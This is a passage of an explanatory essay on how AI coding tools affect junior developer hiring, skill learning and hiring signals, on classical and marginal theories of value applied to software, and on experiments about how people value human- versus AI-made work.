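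Raymond and Dillon's study comes closest to an experiment. It looks at companies that bought GitHub Copilot when their existing GitHub contract came up for review. The review dates were set before Copilot was available to companies, so they should be unrelated to hiring plans. Compared with companies still awaiting review, those a year past it were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month.

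After scaling for low take-up, as in the Copilot trials, the researchers estimate that companies that bought Copilot because of the review cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39. The interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the roles with the most coding, and they estimate that adoption cut this share to 52%.

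Several checks support the result. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants, so the reviews were not simply occasions for cutting budgets. Adopters also did not shift hiring to India, where it fell, if anything, more than at headquarters. Departures did not rise. Total technical staff did not change detectably, since a year's hiring is small compared with the existing workforce.

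Raymond and Dillon also estimate that the general contraction in technical jobs accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, which is a reason not to attribute the whole decline among young developers to AI. Their data end in June 2025 and mostly concern autocomplete and chat, so they don't show the effects of coding agents since then. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it.

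In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among early-career workers. Their earlier research found that AI had little effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. Evidence from other countries is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a UK study in which companies with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors.

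The Danish result and the American ones can both be true. "Not the main cause" doesn't rule out a smaller effect, and American employers may have moved faster. The Danish comparison, like Chen and Stratton's, can't detect a fall in hiring that affects adopters and other employers alike.

### Why beginners might be affected first

Newer staff seemed to gain most from AI in the Copilot trials, so it is odd that companies would want fewer of them. One proposed explanation distinguishes codified knowledge from tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the rules of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. No manual explains, for example, why a company's budgeting app rounds its totals in an odd way, or which customer will complain if that changes.

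Language models learn from text, so they should be good at tasks that rely on written knowledge and poor at those that rely on knowledge gained through experience. New graduates mostly have the first kind of knowledge. Experienced developers have both, and AI gives them a cheap source of the written knowledge they used to get from junior colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to distinguish occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they work through tasks with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The association shrank steadily with age, to less than 1 point for workers over 40. Working with the model was associated with growth 2.4 points faster for workers aged 41 to 49.

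They also had a language model score 7,514 job titles for how much codified and tacit knowledge each requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and older people's grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of graduates, only the pattern for older people remains significant, so the slower growth for young people can't be separated from other changes affecting young graduates.

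Job advertisements give more direct evidence. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched advertisements to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. They found little sign that AI was also helping juniors take on work that used to need a senior, which would offset the loss.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that the managers it surveyed were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee when the tasks were complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Survey answers are weak evidence of what managers will do, but these are consistent with what happened at the Copilot adopters, where junior hiring fell in coding-heavy roles but not in infrastructure, security or hardware design.

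### Where senior developers would come from

According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), besides getting work done, entry-level jobs let employers see who is good, teach newcomers how the company does things, and build a pool of people to promote.

Cheap AI-generated code raises the net cost of training junior developers. Suppose a junior developer costs a company $100,000 a year in pay and another $20,000 in senior colleagues' time. If she does routine work that would otherwise cost $90,000, the company is spending $30,000 a year on her training. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the company is spending $110,000 a year on her training. It recovers that money only if she becomes good and stays, but a rival that trained nobody can offer her a higher salary once she is skilled. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training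 to others, even though it wants a good supply of senior developers.

The shortage may correct itself. If experienced developers become scarce, their pay will rise, more people will want to become developers, and companies will have more reason to train their own. But training takes years, so a company that hired no juniors in 2024 will first notice the gap in about 2029, when it looks for people with five years' experience in its own code. By then, AI might do much of what senior developers do now, which would make the missing training matter less, and companies that stop hiring juniors are in effect betting on this.

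In the Copilot study, outside hiring for experienced engineering jobs fell by about 13%, while the number of such jobs filled from within did not change. Raymond and Dillon see this as a shift towards people who already know the company. A company can't hire such people from a rival, and it will have fewer of them if fewer developers start there, which makes cutting entry-level hiring look riskier.

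The shift away from entry-level hiring may be further along in South Korea. Its large technology companies used to recruit new engineers in yearly groups, but according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), leading companies now hire experienced people as needed. IT job postings fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level jobs. According to the article, it is hard to establish how much of this is due to AI.

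### Learning to program with AI

Juniors who do find work may also learn less on the job. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 developers, mostly junior, to build two small features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that would write correct code on request, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without using AI.

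Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a developer most needs to check an agent's work. Using the assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written, scored about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it. Those who let it write everything scored far lower. The researchers did not assign people to these ways of working, though, so the more curious or able participants may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after a short task, and the trial did not measure what happens over a year of work.

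An earlier experiment by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) had a more encouraging result. They taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, half of whom could use an AI code generator during the lessons. Those with the generator completed more of the exercises, and a week later they did at least as well as the others on a test without it. One likely reason is that after each exercise every learner had to change the finished code by hand, which required reading it. Employers could ask new developers to do the same, but those who measure developers by merged pull requests give them a reason to skip this step.

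### Judging applicants

Employers can't see directly whether an applicant is a good programmer, so they rely on signs such as code samples, test exercises and open-source contributions. These signs work because good programmers produce them more easily than bad ones, but AI reduces that difference.

Suppose 100 people apply for a junior job and 20 of them are strong. Without AI, 18 of the strong applicants and 8 of the 80 weaker ones pass a take-home exercise, so 69% of those who pass are strong. If everyone uses AI, perhaps 19 of the strong and 56 of the weaker applicants pass. Only 25% of those who pass are then strong, barely more than the 20% expected from choosing at random.

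The effect measured so far is smaller than in this example. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) cites an experiment with written pitches in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to identify real expertise by about 4% to 9%. Some employers, such as Amazon and Goldman Sachs, have been worried enough to restrict applicants' use of AI in interviews.

Beginners should suffer most, because applicants with a long record of work have other ways to prove themselves. Ye looked for signs of this among developers on public companies' open-source projects. Copilot was more useful in some programming languages than in others, so Ye compared developers who mostly used the languages where it was more useful with everyone else, before and after its launch in June 2022. Among developers newer to GitHub, those more exposed to Copilot became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change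 employers in a given quarter. Those who had created original projects tended to move to better jobs, while those who had mostly written code tended to move to worse ones. This pattern did not appear in moves within a company or in moves by longer-established developers.

One would expect that result if outside employers had stopped trusting code as evidence of ability, since current employers already know what their staff can do. But everyone in the study already had a job and a public record, so the study is only indirect evidence about people applying for their first job.

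The Copilot study suggests that weaker signals are not the main reason for the fall in junior hiring. If companies wanted juniors but couldn't tell which ones were good, they would probably have kept advertising and taken longer to choose, or relied more on degrees. But a year after their contract reviews, companies had 14% fewer technical vacancies open than companies still waiting for one, and vacancies stayed open for about as long. The junior engineers they hired had much the same education and experience as earlier ones. Companies increased their demands for experience and higher degrees only for senior hires.

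## The labour theory of value applied to software

AI coding tools reduce the labour needed to make software. The labour theory of value holds that the labour needed to make a good governs its exchange value, meaning what people will give for it in money or other goods, provided that others can make more of it. Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx developed the theory between 1776 and 1867. From the 1870s, most economists abandoned it and began to explain value by what buyers want and what supply costs.

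The labour theory of value implies that hand-written code loses value once most developers can produce the same thing faster, even though a person has put more work into it.

### Smith, Ricardo and Marx on value

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith called labour the real measure of what goods exchange for, and said the real price of a thing is the "toil and trouble" of getting it. For example, if hunters usually need twice as much labour to kill a beaver as a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. Smith limited this rule to an early society without private land or accumulated capital. In a modern economy, the price also has to cover the owners' profits and the landlords' rent, as AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* explains.

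Smith also saw that some hours of work contain more labour than others. An hour in a trade that took ten years to learn may contain more labour than a month of ordinary work. Nobody can measure the difference exactly, so buyers and sellers settle it roughly by bargaining.

Ricardo made the rule stricter in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Smith had sometimes measured a good's value by the labour needed to make it and sometimes by the labour it could buy. Ricardo kept only the first measure, and insisted that value depends on the quantity of labour, whatever the workers earn. His rule includes indirect labour. The value of a pair of cotton stockings depends on the work of the farmer, the sailors, the spinner, the weaver, the shopkeeper and the engineers who built the machines. If shipbuilders need fewer workers, stockings get a little cheaper, as does everything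 else the ships carry. An AI model is the software equivalent of the ship, because a small part of the work of building it goes into every program that developers write with it.

Ricardo's rule has an exception for goods that no amount of labour can multiply, such as rare statues, old coins and wines from one small vineyard. Their prices depend on how rich the buyers are and how much they want the goods. The rule also requires that competition in producing the goods "operates without restraint". People can easily make more software, but competition in producing it is often restrained.

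In *Capital* (1867), Marx distinguished a good's use value, its usefulness, from its exchange value, the proportion in which it trades for other goods. If a sack of wheat trades for a certain weight of iron, he argued, the two must contain equal amounts of something. He ruled out physical properties, because they matter only for a good's usefulness, and the usefulness of wheat and iron can't be compared in trade. All they still have in common is that people worked to produce them. Marx concluded that their value consists of labour in general, whether farming or smelting, measured by time.

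### The hand-loom weavers and the 100-hour feature

Marx argued that the value of a good depends on socially necessary labour time, which is the time needed to make it under normal conditions, with the average skill and intensity of work of the day. Any extra time adds no value. He was answering an objection he had raised himself, that if every hour of work added value, the slowest and clumsiest workers would make the most valuable goods.

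Marx's example was English weaving. Power looms probably halved the labour needed to turn a given quantity of yarn into cloth. Hand-loom weavers still took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted for only half an hour, so their cloth lost half its value.

Suppose a software feature used to take 100 hours by hand, and developers now normally finish it in 40 with AI, including the time they spend checking the code. A developer who still spends 100 hours on it produces only 40 hours' worth of value. If an hour of labour corresponds to $100, the feature's value has fallen from $10,000 to $4,000, and each hour she works counts as only 24 minutes.

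The fall is gradual, because the average changes only as the new method spreads. If developers make a share *a* of such features with AI, the average time is 100(1 − *a*) + 40*a* hours:

| Share made with AI | Average hours | An hour by hand counts for | An hour with AI counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 25% | 85 | 51 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 50% | 70 | 42 minutes | 105 minutes |
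| All | 40 | 24 minutes | 60 minutes |

The last column shows why companies hurry to adopt a faster method. Marx gives the example of a manufacturer who finds a way to make an article for ninepence when his rivals' version is worth one shilling (twelve pence). He has twice as many articles to sell, so he charges tenpence to attract buyers and still earns an extra penny on each. His rivals then have to adopt the method too, and the extra profit disappears. In the same way, an early user of AI might sell the 100-hour feature for $8,000 when it took her only $4,000 worth of labour. Once everybody uses AI, she can sell it for only $4,000.

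The normal time for a task is not always clear. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer with AI on projects they knew well, so AI had not lowered the necessary time for that work. Chen and Stratton found that reviewing took more labour after companies adopted agents. If an agent writes a feature in one hour but colleagues need 50 hours to make it safe to merge, the necessary time is 51 hours.

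Labour also creates no value if nobody wants the result, whether the work took 100 hours or 40. Many of the apps that people have published since agents became common have almost no users. A tool that a company builds for its own staff is useful, but the company doesn't sell it, so in Marx's terms it is not a commodity.

### Why Marx thought machines create no value

In Marx's account, a machine passes its value on to the goods it helps to make as it wears out. If it cost £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days, it adds £1 to each day's product. It can't add more than it cost, however useful it is. Marx called spending on machines and materials constant capital, because its value reappears unchanged in the product.

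Marx called spending on wages variable capital because workers can add more value than they are paid. In one of his examples, a worker earns five shillings for a twelve-hour day but adds that much value in ten hours. The employer keeps the value added in the other two hours, which Marx called surplus value and considered the source of profit.

For the software feature, the cost of the AI tool is equivalent to the machine's wear. At Anthropic's average of $13 per developer per active day, the tool costs $65 for five eight-hour days, so the feature is worth about $4,065. The 60 hours that AI saves no longer count towards the price, and the tool does not create value in their place.

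The words "transferring" and "creating" make value sound like a substance that flows from one object to another. *Constant and Variable Capital*, a commentary on this chapter of Marx, calls the wording misleading because value is a social aspect of labour. On that reading, the claim that machines create no value is about how an economy that pays people to work sets its prices, and it doesn't deny that machines do useful things.

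### Whether AI changes the argument

Wright's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) presents the case against Marx as a thought experiment. A taxi company puts its drivers in boxes where passengers can't see them, then replaces each driver with a robot that drives the same way and costs exactly the driver's wage. Fares, costs and profits stay the same, so if the human drivers were producing a profit, the robots seem to produce one too.

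Wright, who wants to defend Marx, considers most Marxist replies inadequate. Some Marxists reply that value is by definition a relationship between people, but this restates the theory instead of defending it, and critics can just as well calculate the "surplus value" of oil or corn. Others reply that people build the machines, but people have always built them with the help of earlier machines.

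Wright himself argues that Marx was explaining changes in profit, and that only people cause these changes, by working harder or finding better methods. If demand for food deliveries rises, human drivers notice and start carrying meals, while the robots keep driving passengers. Wright concedes that more capable machines might one day create value too, at least for a time.

That concession matters more now than in 2021. An agent can already try many ways of making a program run faster and keep those that work, which is the kind of improvement Wright reserved for people. Developers still choose the goal and check the result, so the case is not clear-cut, but a theory that depends on what machines can't do gets weaker as models improve.

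Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects Wright's answer for this reason and offers one that doesn't depend on ability. Machines can't be a lasting source of profit because companies buy and sell them like any other good:

1. Suppose a robot makes goods over its lifetime that sell for more than the robot costs.
2. Other companies see the profit and buy the same robot.
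3. They produce more of the goods, and the price falls.
4. This continues until the goods sell for no more than the robot cost, and the profit is gone.

The same would happen with coding agents. If every company can rent the same agent, none can keep charging much more than the rent for what the agent produces alone. If one company has a better agent and doesn't share it, it can charge what the work would cost its rivals and keep the difference. Ross regards this difference as profit taken from the rivals, not as new value.

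The argument about competition is convincing, and many economists who reject Marx would accept it. It is harder to show why it doesn't also apply to workers. If a developer brings in more than her salary, other companies should offer her more until the gap closes. Ross replies that workers own nothing but their ability to work, so they have to accept employers' terms, and that perfect competition would drive wages down to subsistence. This is hard to reconcile with software developers' pay, which is far above subsistence. Marxists can say that this pay covers the cost of developers' long training, but part of it probably reflects scarcity, which the labour theory does not explain.

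In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) treats an AI model as a store of other people's labour, gathered from the text, images and online work of millions. Workers now have to buy tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models, so they pay to automate part of their own jobs. Pasquinelli also expects AI to tend towards monopoly, because it extends to a whole society's knowledge.

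Coding models get their ability from public code that developers wrote, often as unpaid volunteers. Not all of this past labour necessarily adds to the price of new code. In Marx's theory, a machine passes on only the value it has, and competition drives that value down to what it would cost to make the machine today.

### Software that costs almost nothing to copy

A second copy of a program takes almost no labour to make. If the labour needed to reproduce a good sets its value, a copy of a budgeting app should cost next to nothing, even if the first copy took thousands of hours. Marx noticed a similar problem with knowledge in *Theories of Surplus Value*, where he wrote that the product of mental work always sells far below its value, because reproducing it takes so much less time than the original discovery. His example was the binomial theorem, a rule in algebra that a schoolboy can learn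 in an hour.

Software companies nevertheless charge for copies, mostly because copyright lets them stop others from copying the code and selling it for less. Many companies also keep the program on their own computers and sell access to it, and customers who have stored years of data in one product are reluctant to switch. Ricardo's rule assumes unrestrained competition, so it does not apply to such sales.

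Dividing the original labour among the copies doesn't make the labour theory of value work for software. If an app took 2,000 hours to build, each copy represents 12 minutes of labour with 10,000 customers and two hours with 1,000. The labour per copy depends on how many people buy the app, which depends on its price, so it can't explain the price.

Cheaper code affects these prices indirectly, by making it cheaper to compete. At $100 an hour, the app cost $200,000 to build, and its owner charges each customer $30. A rival who expects 5,000 customers would have to charge $40 to recover the same cost. If AI cuts the work to 800 hours, the rival needs only $80,000, or $16 a customer, and can undercut the owner. Copyright protects the owner's code but doesn't stop a rival from writing a new program that does the same job. The owner may then have to lower the price, even though the app's code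 is unchanged and was written before AI tools existed.

The effect is weaker if customers stay out of habit or the rival has to spend the savings on advertising. It is stronger for software a developer writes to order for one customer. The developer sells that work once, and other developers can bid for the job, so the 100-hour feature fits the labour theory much better than a downloaded app does.

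### What one more unit is worth

In the early 1870s, William Stanley Jevons and the Austrian economist Carl Menger independently proposed a different explanation of value, which Menger's follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later used to attack Marx. Jevons's paradox about coal is now part of the debate about developers' jobs.

Menger argued in *Principles of Economics* (1871) that a good's value depends on the importance of the wants that people could not satisfy without it. Neither the labour that went into it nor the labour needed to make another determines its value. In an example quoted in *Carl Menger and the Labor Theory of Value*, he says a diamond is worth the same whether someone stumbles on it or spends a thousand days digging it up.

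The value of a good depends on the least important want that the available supply can satisfy. Suppose a company wants four software features, which would save it $12,000, $8,000, $5,000 and $3,000. If each costs $10,000 to build, the company orders only the first. If AI cuts the cost to $4,000, it orders the first three. It pays about $4,000 for each, including the one that saves $12,000, because competing developers will supply any of them at that price.

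Labour still matters in this account because it affects how much people supply. Jevons argued that the cost of production determines supply, supply determines how much people want one more unit, and that determines value. Later economists combined supply and demand and concluded that the price settles where the amount buyers will pay for one more unit equals the cost of supplying it.

This account covers rare wine and downloaded apps as well as cloth, without needing exceptions. Supplying one more copy of an app costs almost nothing, so its price depends on how much customers want it and on how well its owner can keep others from offering the same thing.

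### Objections to the labour theory

Menger's diamond is a weaker objection than it looks. Socially necessary labour time includes only the labour usually needed to find a diamond, so it also implies that a lucky finder's diamond sells for as much as any other. Marx wrote that if people could turn carbon into diamonds with little labour, diamonds might become cheaper than bricks. Menger and Ricardo disagree about causation. Menger's view is that people spend a thousand days digging because others badly want diamonds, while Ricardo's is that diamonds stay expensive because anyone who wants another has to pay for the digging. Both can be true, since high prices attract diggers and the cost of digging limits how low prices can stay.

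**Labour may not be the only thing that goods have in common.** Böhm-Bawerk pointed out that wheat and iron are also both useful, scarce and in demand, so Marx had no good reason to single out labour. Marx had thought it misguided to demand a proof. In a reply quoted in Pilling's *Marx's Capital* (1980), he wrote that every child knows what would happen to a country that stopped working. Every society has to divide its labour among different tasks, and under capitalism prices do this. But as Wright notes, prices also divide up land, oil and machines, so this doesn't show that labour is special.

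**Hours of different kinds of work are hard to add up.** If a senior developer's hour counts as three of a junior's, the theory has to explain why. Basing the ratio on their wages is circular, since the theory would then use market prices to explain market prices. Followers of Menger press this point. An essay in Mises Daily argues that because labour is for sale, its price needs explaining too.

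Ricardo wanted to explain changes in prices. He thought relative pay between trades hardly changed from year to year, so it could not be what made cloth cheaper. This argument works less well for software today. If AI changes which skills are scarce, it changes relative pay at the same time as it cuts the hours needed to write software.

**Time and capital affect prices too**, as Ricardo admitted. In one of his examples, a manufacturer employs 20 men for two years at £1,000 a year and sells the product at the end. To make a profit of 10% a year, the manufacturer must charge £2,310. Another employs 40 men for one year at £2,000 and charges £2,200 to make the same rate of profit. Both products took 40 man-years of labour, but the first costs 5% more because its maker waited longer to be paid.

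Ricardo thought such effects were small. He estimated that a rise in wages could change relative prices by 6% or 7% at most, while savings in labour changed them constantly and by much more. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as an approximation. A fall from 100 hours to 40 cuts labour by 60%, which is much larger than the effect Ricardo estimated for wages. The approximation would get worse if most of the cost of code shifted from developers' hours to data centres, whose owners need a return on money they spent years earlier.

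Marx accepted that prices differ from labour values, but he assumed they were proportional in the first volume of *Capital* to simplify the argument. In the third volume he tried to explain the difference, and economists still argue about whether he succeeded.

Some sympathetic readers have responded by giving up part of the theory. Screpanti, in *Rethinking Exploitation*, keeps Marx's account of how employers extract surplus value from workers but finds his concept of labour value clumsy. Elson (1979), in *The Value Theory of Labour*, argues that Marx was mainly trying to explain labour and the form it takes under capitalism, and that people who look for a theory of prices misread him. Elson's reading avoids many of the objections, but it also means a developer can't use Marx's theory to predict what her feature will sell for.

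### Where the two accounts agree and where they differ

The two accounts give almost the same answer for the 100-hour feature, as long as buyers care only about what it does and not about its provenance, meaning who or what made it. On the labour theory, the normal time has fallen to 40 hours, so the price falls to about $4,000. On the marginal account, developers with AI will supply the feature for about $4,000, so nobody has a reason to pay more. Both imply that the price falls for every version of the feature, including one that a developer wrote by hand, and that her extra 60 hours earn her nothing. (If some buyers do want human work for its own sake, it resembles Ricardo's rare wines.)

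The accounts explain profit differently. If an employer sells the feature for $4,065 after paying $65 for the AI tool and $2,400 to a developer who worked 40 hours at $60 an hour, the profit is $1,600. For Marx, the developer added $4,000 of value, worked 24 hours to cover her own pay and worked the other 16 unpaid for her employer.

On the marginal account, the $1,600 pays for whatever else the employer contributed, such as an office, a sales team and taking the risk that the customer wouldn't buy. Böhm-Bawerk added compensation for waiting, because the employer pays the developer now and gets the customer's money later. Competition should reduce anything left over. Wright replies that economists favour this view because it justifies the owners' income, but that wouldn't make the view wrong. The feature's price is $4,065 on both accounts, so it isn't evidence for either.

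The difference grows if software needs no labour at all. Suppose an agent builds the feature from a one-line request, nobody has to check it, and the computing costs $50. On the marginal account, the price falls to about $50 and stays there for as long as chips and electricity are scarce, and the income goes to whoever owns them.

Under the labour theory, the $50 can last only as long as people still work to make the chips and generate the power. Ross imagines a robot that spends four hours a day maintaining and reproducing itself and six hours making goods to sell. With perfect competition, the price of those goods falls to zero. They are just as useful, but their owner can't profit from them, and Ross says such an economy would no longer be capitalist.

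Ross's zero price depends on robots that need nothing scarce. Real robots would need land, energy and metals, and the owners of these resources could charge for them even if nobody worked. Ricardo and Marx would have called such income rent and explained it separately from value. The marginal account explains rent in the same way as other prices, which makes it the better guide to prices in an economy with very little labour.

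## Whether human-written code is overvalued

Buyers who care only about what a program does will pay no more for a feature that a developer wrote by hand in 100 hours than for the same feature made in 40 hours with AI. The claim that human work is overvalued relative to AI implies that people instead give human work more money or credit than it merits.

Nobody appears to have published a careful argument that human-written code is overvalued. The nearest arguments are about what developers will be worth once AI writes the code. In *When AI Can Do the Work, What's Left of Human Value?*, Xu asks "what exactly remains valuable in the engineer" and answers that value is moving from producing output to framing problems and exercising judgement. A maintainer of the JavaScript runtime Node.js makes a similar case in *The Economics of Judgment* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026). Neither writer argues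 that companies pay engineers too much.

The claim could mean at least three things:

- People rate a piece of work more highly when they think a person made it, even if the work is identical.
- Companies pay developers more than it would cost to get the same result from AI.
- People think that effort deserves payment whatever it produces, and they are wrong.

Each could be true without the others. An unbiased company might overpay its developers because it has not tried AI tools, and a reviewer who looks down on AI-written code might work for a company that pays the right price for it.

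### Effort as a sign of quality

In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three co-authors tested whether people judge a work by how long it took to make. They showed everyone the same poem, but told some readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it.

The second experiment used two abstract paintings by the same artist. The researchers told half the participants that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and told the other half the reverse. People preferred the first painting when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer the second when they thought the second had taken longer. People who considered themselves art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. In the third experiment, participants saw a picture of a piece of medieval armour and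 rated it more highly if they thought the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it instead of 15. The difference was larger when the picture was blurred.

Kruger and his co-authors called this rule of thumb the effort heuristic. The result for the blurred picture is the most relevant to software because it suggests that people rely on effort when they can't judge quality directly. A customer can see the buttons in a budgeting app but not the code behind them.

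The evidence for the effort heuristic is weaker than it first looked. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists a 2023 replication that confirmed the finding about the paintings but not the one about the poem. A revised second attempt at the poem was inconclusive. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the inference from effort to quality depends on which belief people have in mind. Participants prompted to think that good art takes effort drew different conclusions from the same information than those prompted to think that it takes talent. An engineer who believes that good programmers work fast might therefore think less of a feature that took 100 hours.

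Handmade goods also attract a premium, though apparently for another reason. In four marketing studies, shoppers preferred products described as handmade, largely because they felt that such products contained love. Effort, quality and uniqueness did not explain the effect. Shoppers were more interested in buying handmade gifts for people they loved than for distant acquaintances, and they paid more for handmade products when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best. A company choosing payroll software is more like the shoppers who wanted the product that worked best.

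### Ratings, stated prices and actual payments

Many experiments have tested how an AI label changes people's judgment of the same work. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six with 2,965 people. In one, participants valued a painting at about $148 on average when it was labeled as made by a human and $112 when it was labeled as made by an AI. They also guessed that the human had needed 36 hours and the AI 18. In the last experiment, the AI label lowered the estimated value by 62%.

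The label lowered ratings of the artist's skill and of how expensive a picture seemed much more than it affected ratings of how colourful, complex or emotional the picture was. The gap between works labelled as human and as AI narrowed when participants did not have to compare them side by side. Paintings that people believed an artist had made with an AI were rated between the two.

*Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) tested labels on short videos with 618 viewers. An AI label made viewers think the creator had put in less effort, but a "human-made" label made no difference compared with no label, presumably because viewers already assumed a person had made the video. If app buyers think the same way, a developer gains little by advertising her app as hand-written, at least until buyers start to assume that apps are written by AI.

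These studies mostly measure opinions, and people are much more willing to say they value human work than to pay for it. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on such statements. They gave 654 people the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. They told half of them that GPT-4 had written it, while the other half believed that an established author had. Participants could then give up part of a 50-cent bonus, or do a few minutes of typing, to read the ending.

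Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. They were willing to pay almost the same amount for the ending, within 0.2 cents, and to work for almost the same time. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference to what they offered. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on payment. It also measured interest only after people had started reading, so it may miss those who would never open a story with an AI label.

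The closest test for software is *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Participants tried to improve a plain computer game, similar to Tetris or Pong, by sending three rounds of instructions to a coding agent. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent without seeing the resulting game. Other participants then stated what they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain version, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

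In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. Games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also drew lower offers than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game had no detectable effect. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than human-designed games when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers had noticed the information, since they could later recall who had designed a game 93% of the time.

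The agent wrote the code for every game, so the experiment compares human design with AI design, not hand-written code with AI-written code. A minute of play also reveals few of the faults that matter in a program people use for years. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that buyers of simple software don't pay extra for a human maker.

The participants who overvalued human work were the ones who had made it. Before seeing what the AI would do, amateurs predicted that their own games would earn about 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game. This may be ordinary overconfidence rather than a belief about humans in general. In a 2011 study, people offered 63% more for furniture they had assembled themselves than for the same furniture already assembled.

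### What engineers think of identical code

In an experiment described in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to review the same short piece of Python. They told each reviewer that a male or a female colleague had written it, with or without AI. On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated the author's competence at an average of 6.80 when they thought the author had worked without AI and 6.18 when they thought the author had used it, a fall of 9%.

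The engineers marked down the person who had used AI, but they did not think less of the code. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports average ratings of 7.02 and 6.90 for the work itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is often misread as evidence that engineers mark down AI-written code.

Marking an engineer down for using AI can be reasonable. If two colleagues hand in the same correct code and one used AI, reviewers learn less about what that one could do alone, just as employers learn less from a take-home exercise when applicants use AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty was about twice as large for women (0.83 points) as for men (0.41), and using AI is no more revealing about a woman than about a man. The penalty also came from reviewers who had not used the company's AI tool, while those who had used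 it showed no significant bias.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether each piece's description mentioned AI and whether its author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the confidence interval excludes a penalty as large as the one in the earlier experiment.

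Some reviewers may have overlooked the mention of AI, which was in the commit message and not highlighted. At least some noticed it, since 12% of the written feedback on those pieces mentioned AI, compared with 3% on the others. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its engineers are an unusually friendly audience. But the result agrees with what the earlier experiment found among people who used AI, as the great majority of developers now do.

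Reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. Whether the author had used AI did not affect their ratings.

AI reviewers may also favour code labelled as human-written. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge literary passages labelled as human- or AI-written, with the labels sometimes swapped. The labels shifted people's judgements in favour of passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, and the models' by 34.3. Nobody knows whether models treat code the same way, but companies that use AI reviewers could easily find out by rerunning them on old pull requests with the author's name changed.

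### When it matters who wrote the code

A buyer with no preference for human-written code may still want to know who wrote a program, because authorship can be evidence of qualities she can't see. Suppose that 30% of AI-written features and 10% of hand-written ones contain a hidden fault that costs $10,000 to fix. Before buying, she should expect average repair costs of $3,000 for an AI-written feature and $1,000 for a hand-written one. If a thorough test then shows that a particular feature has no fault, knowing who wrote it no longer helps her predict repairs. Authorship therefore matters less to buyers who can inspect the code well.

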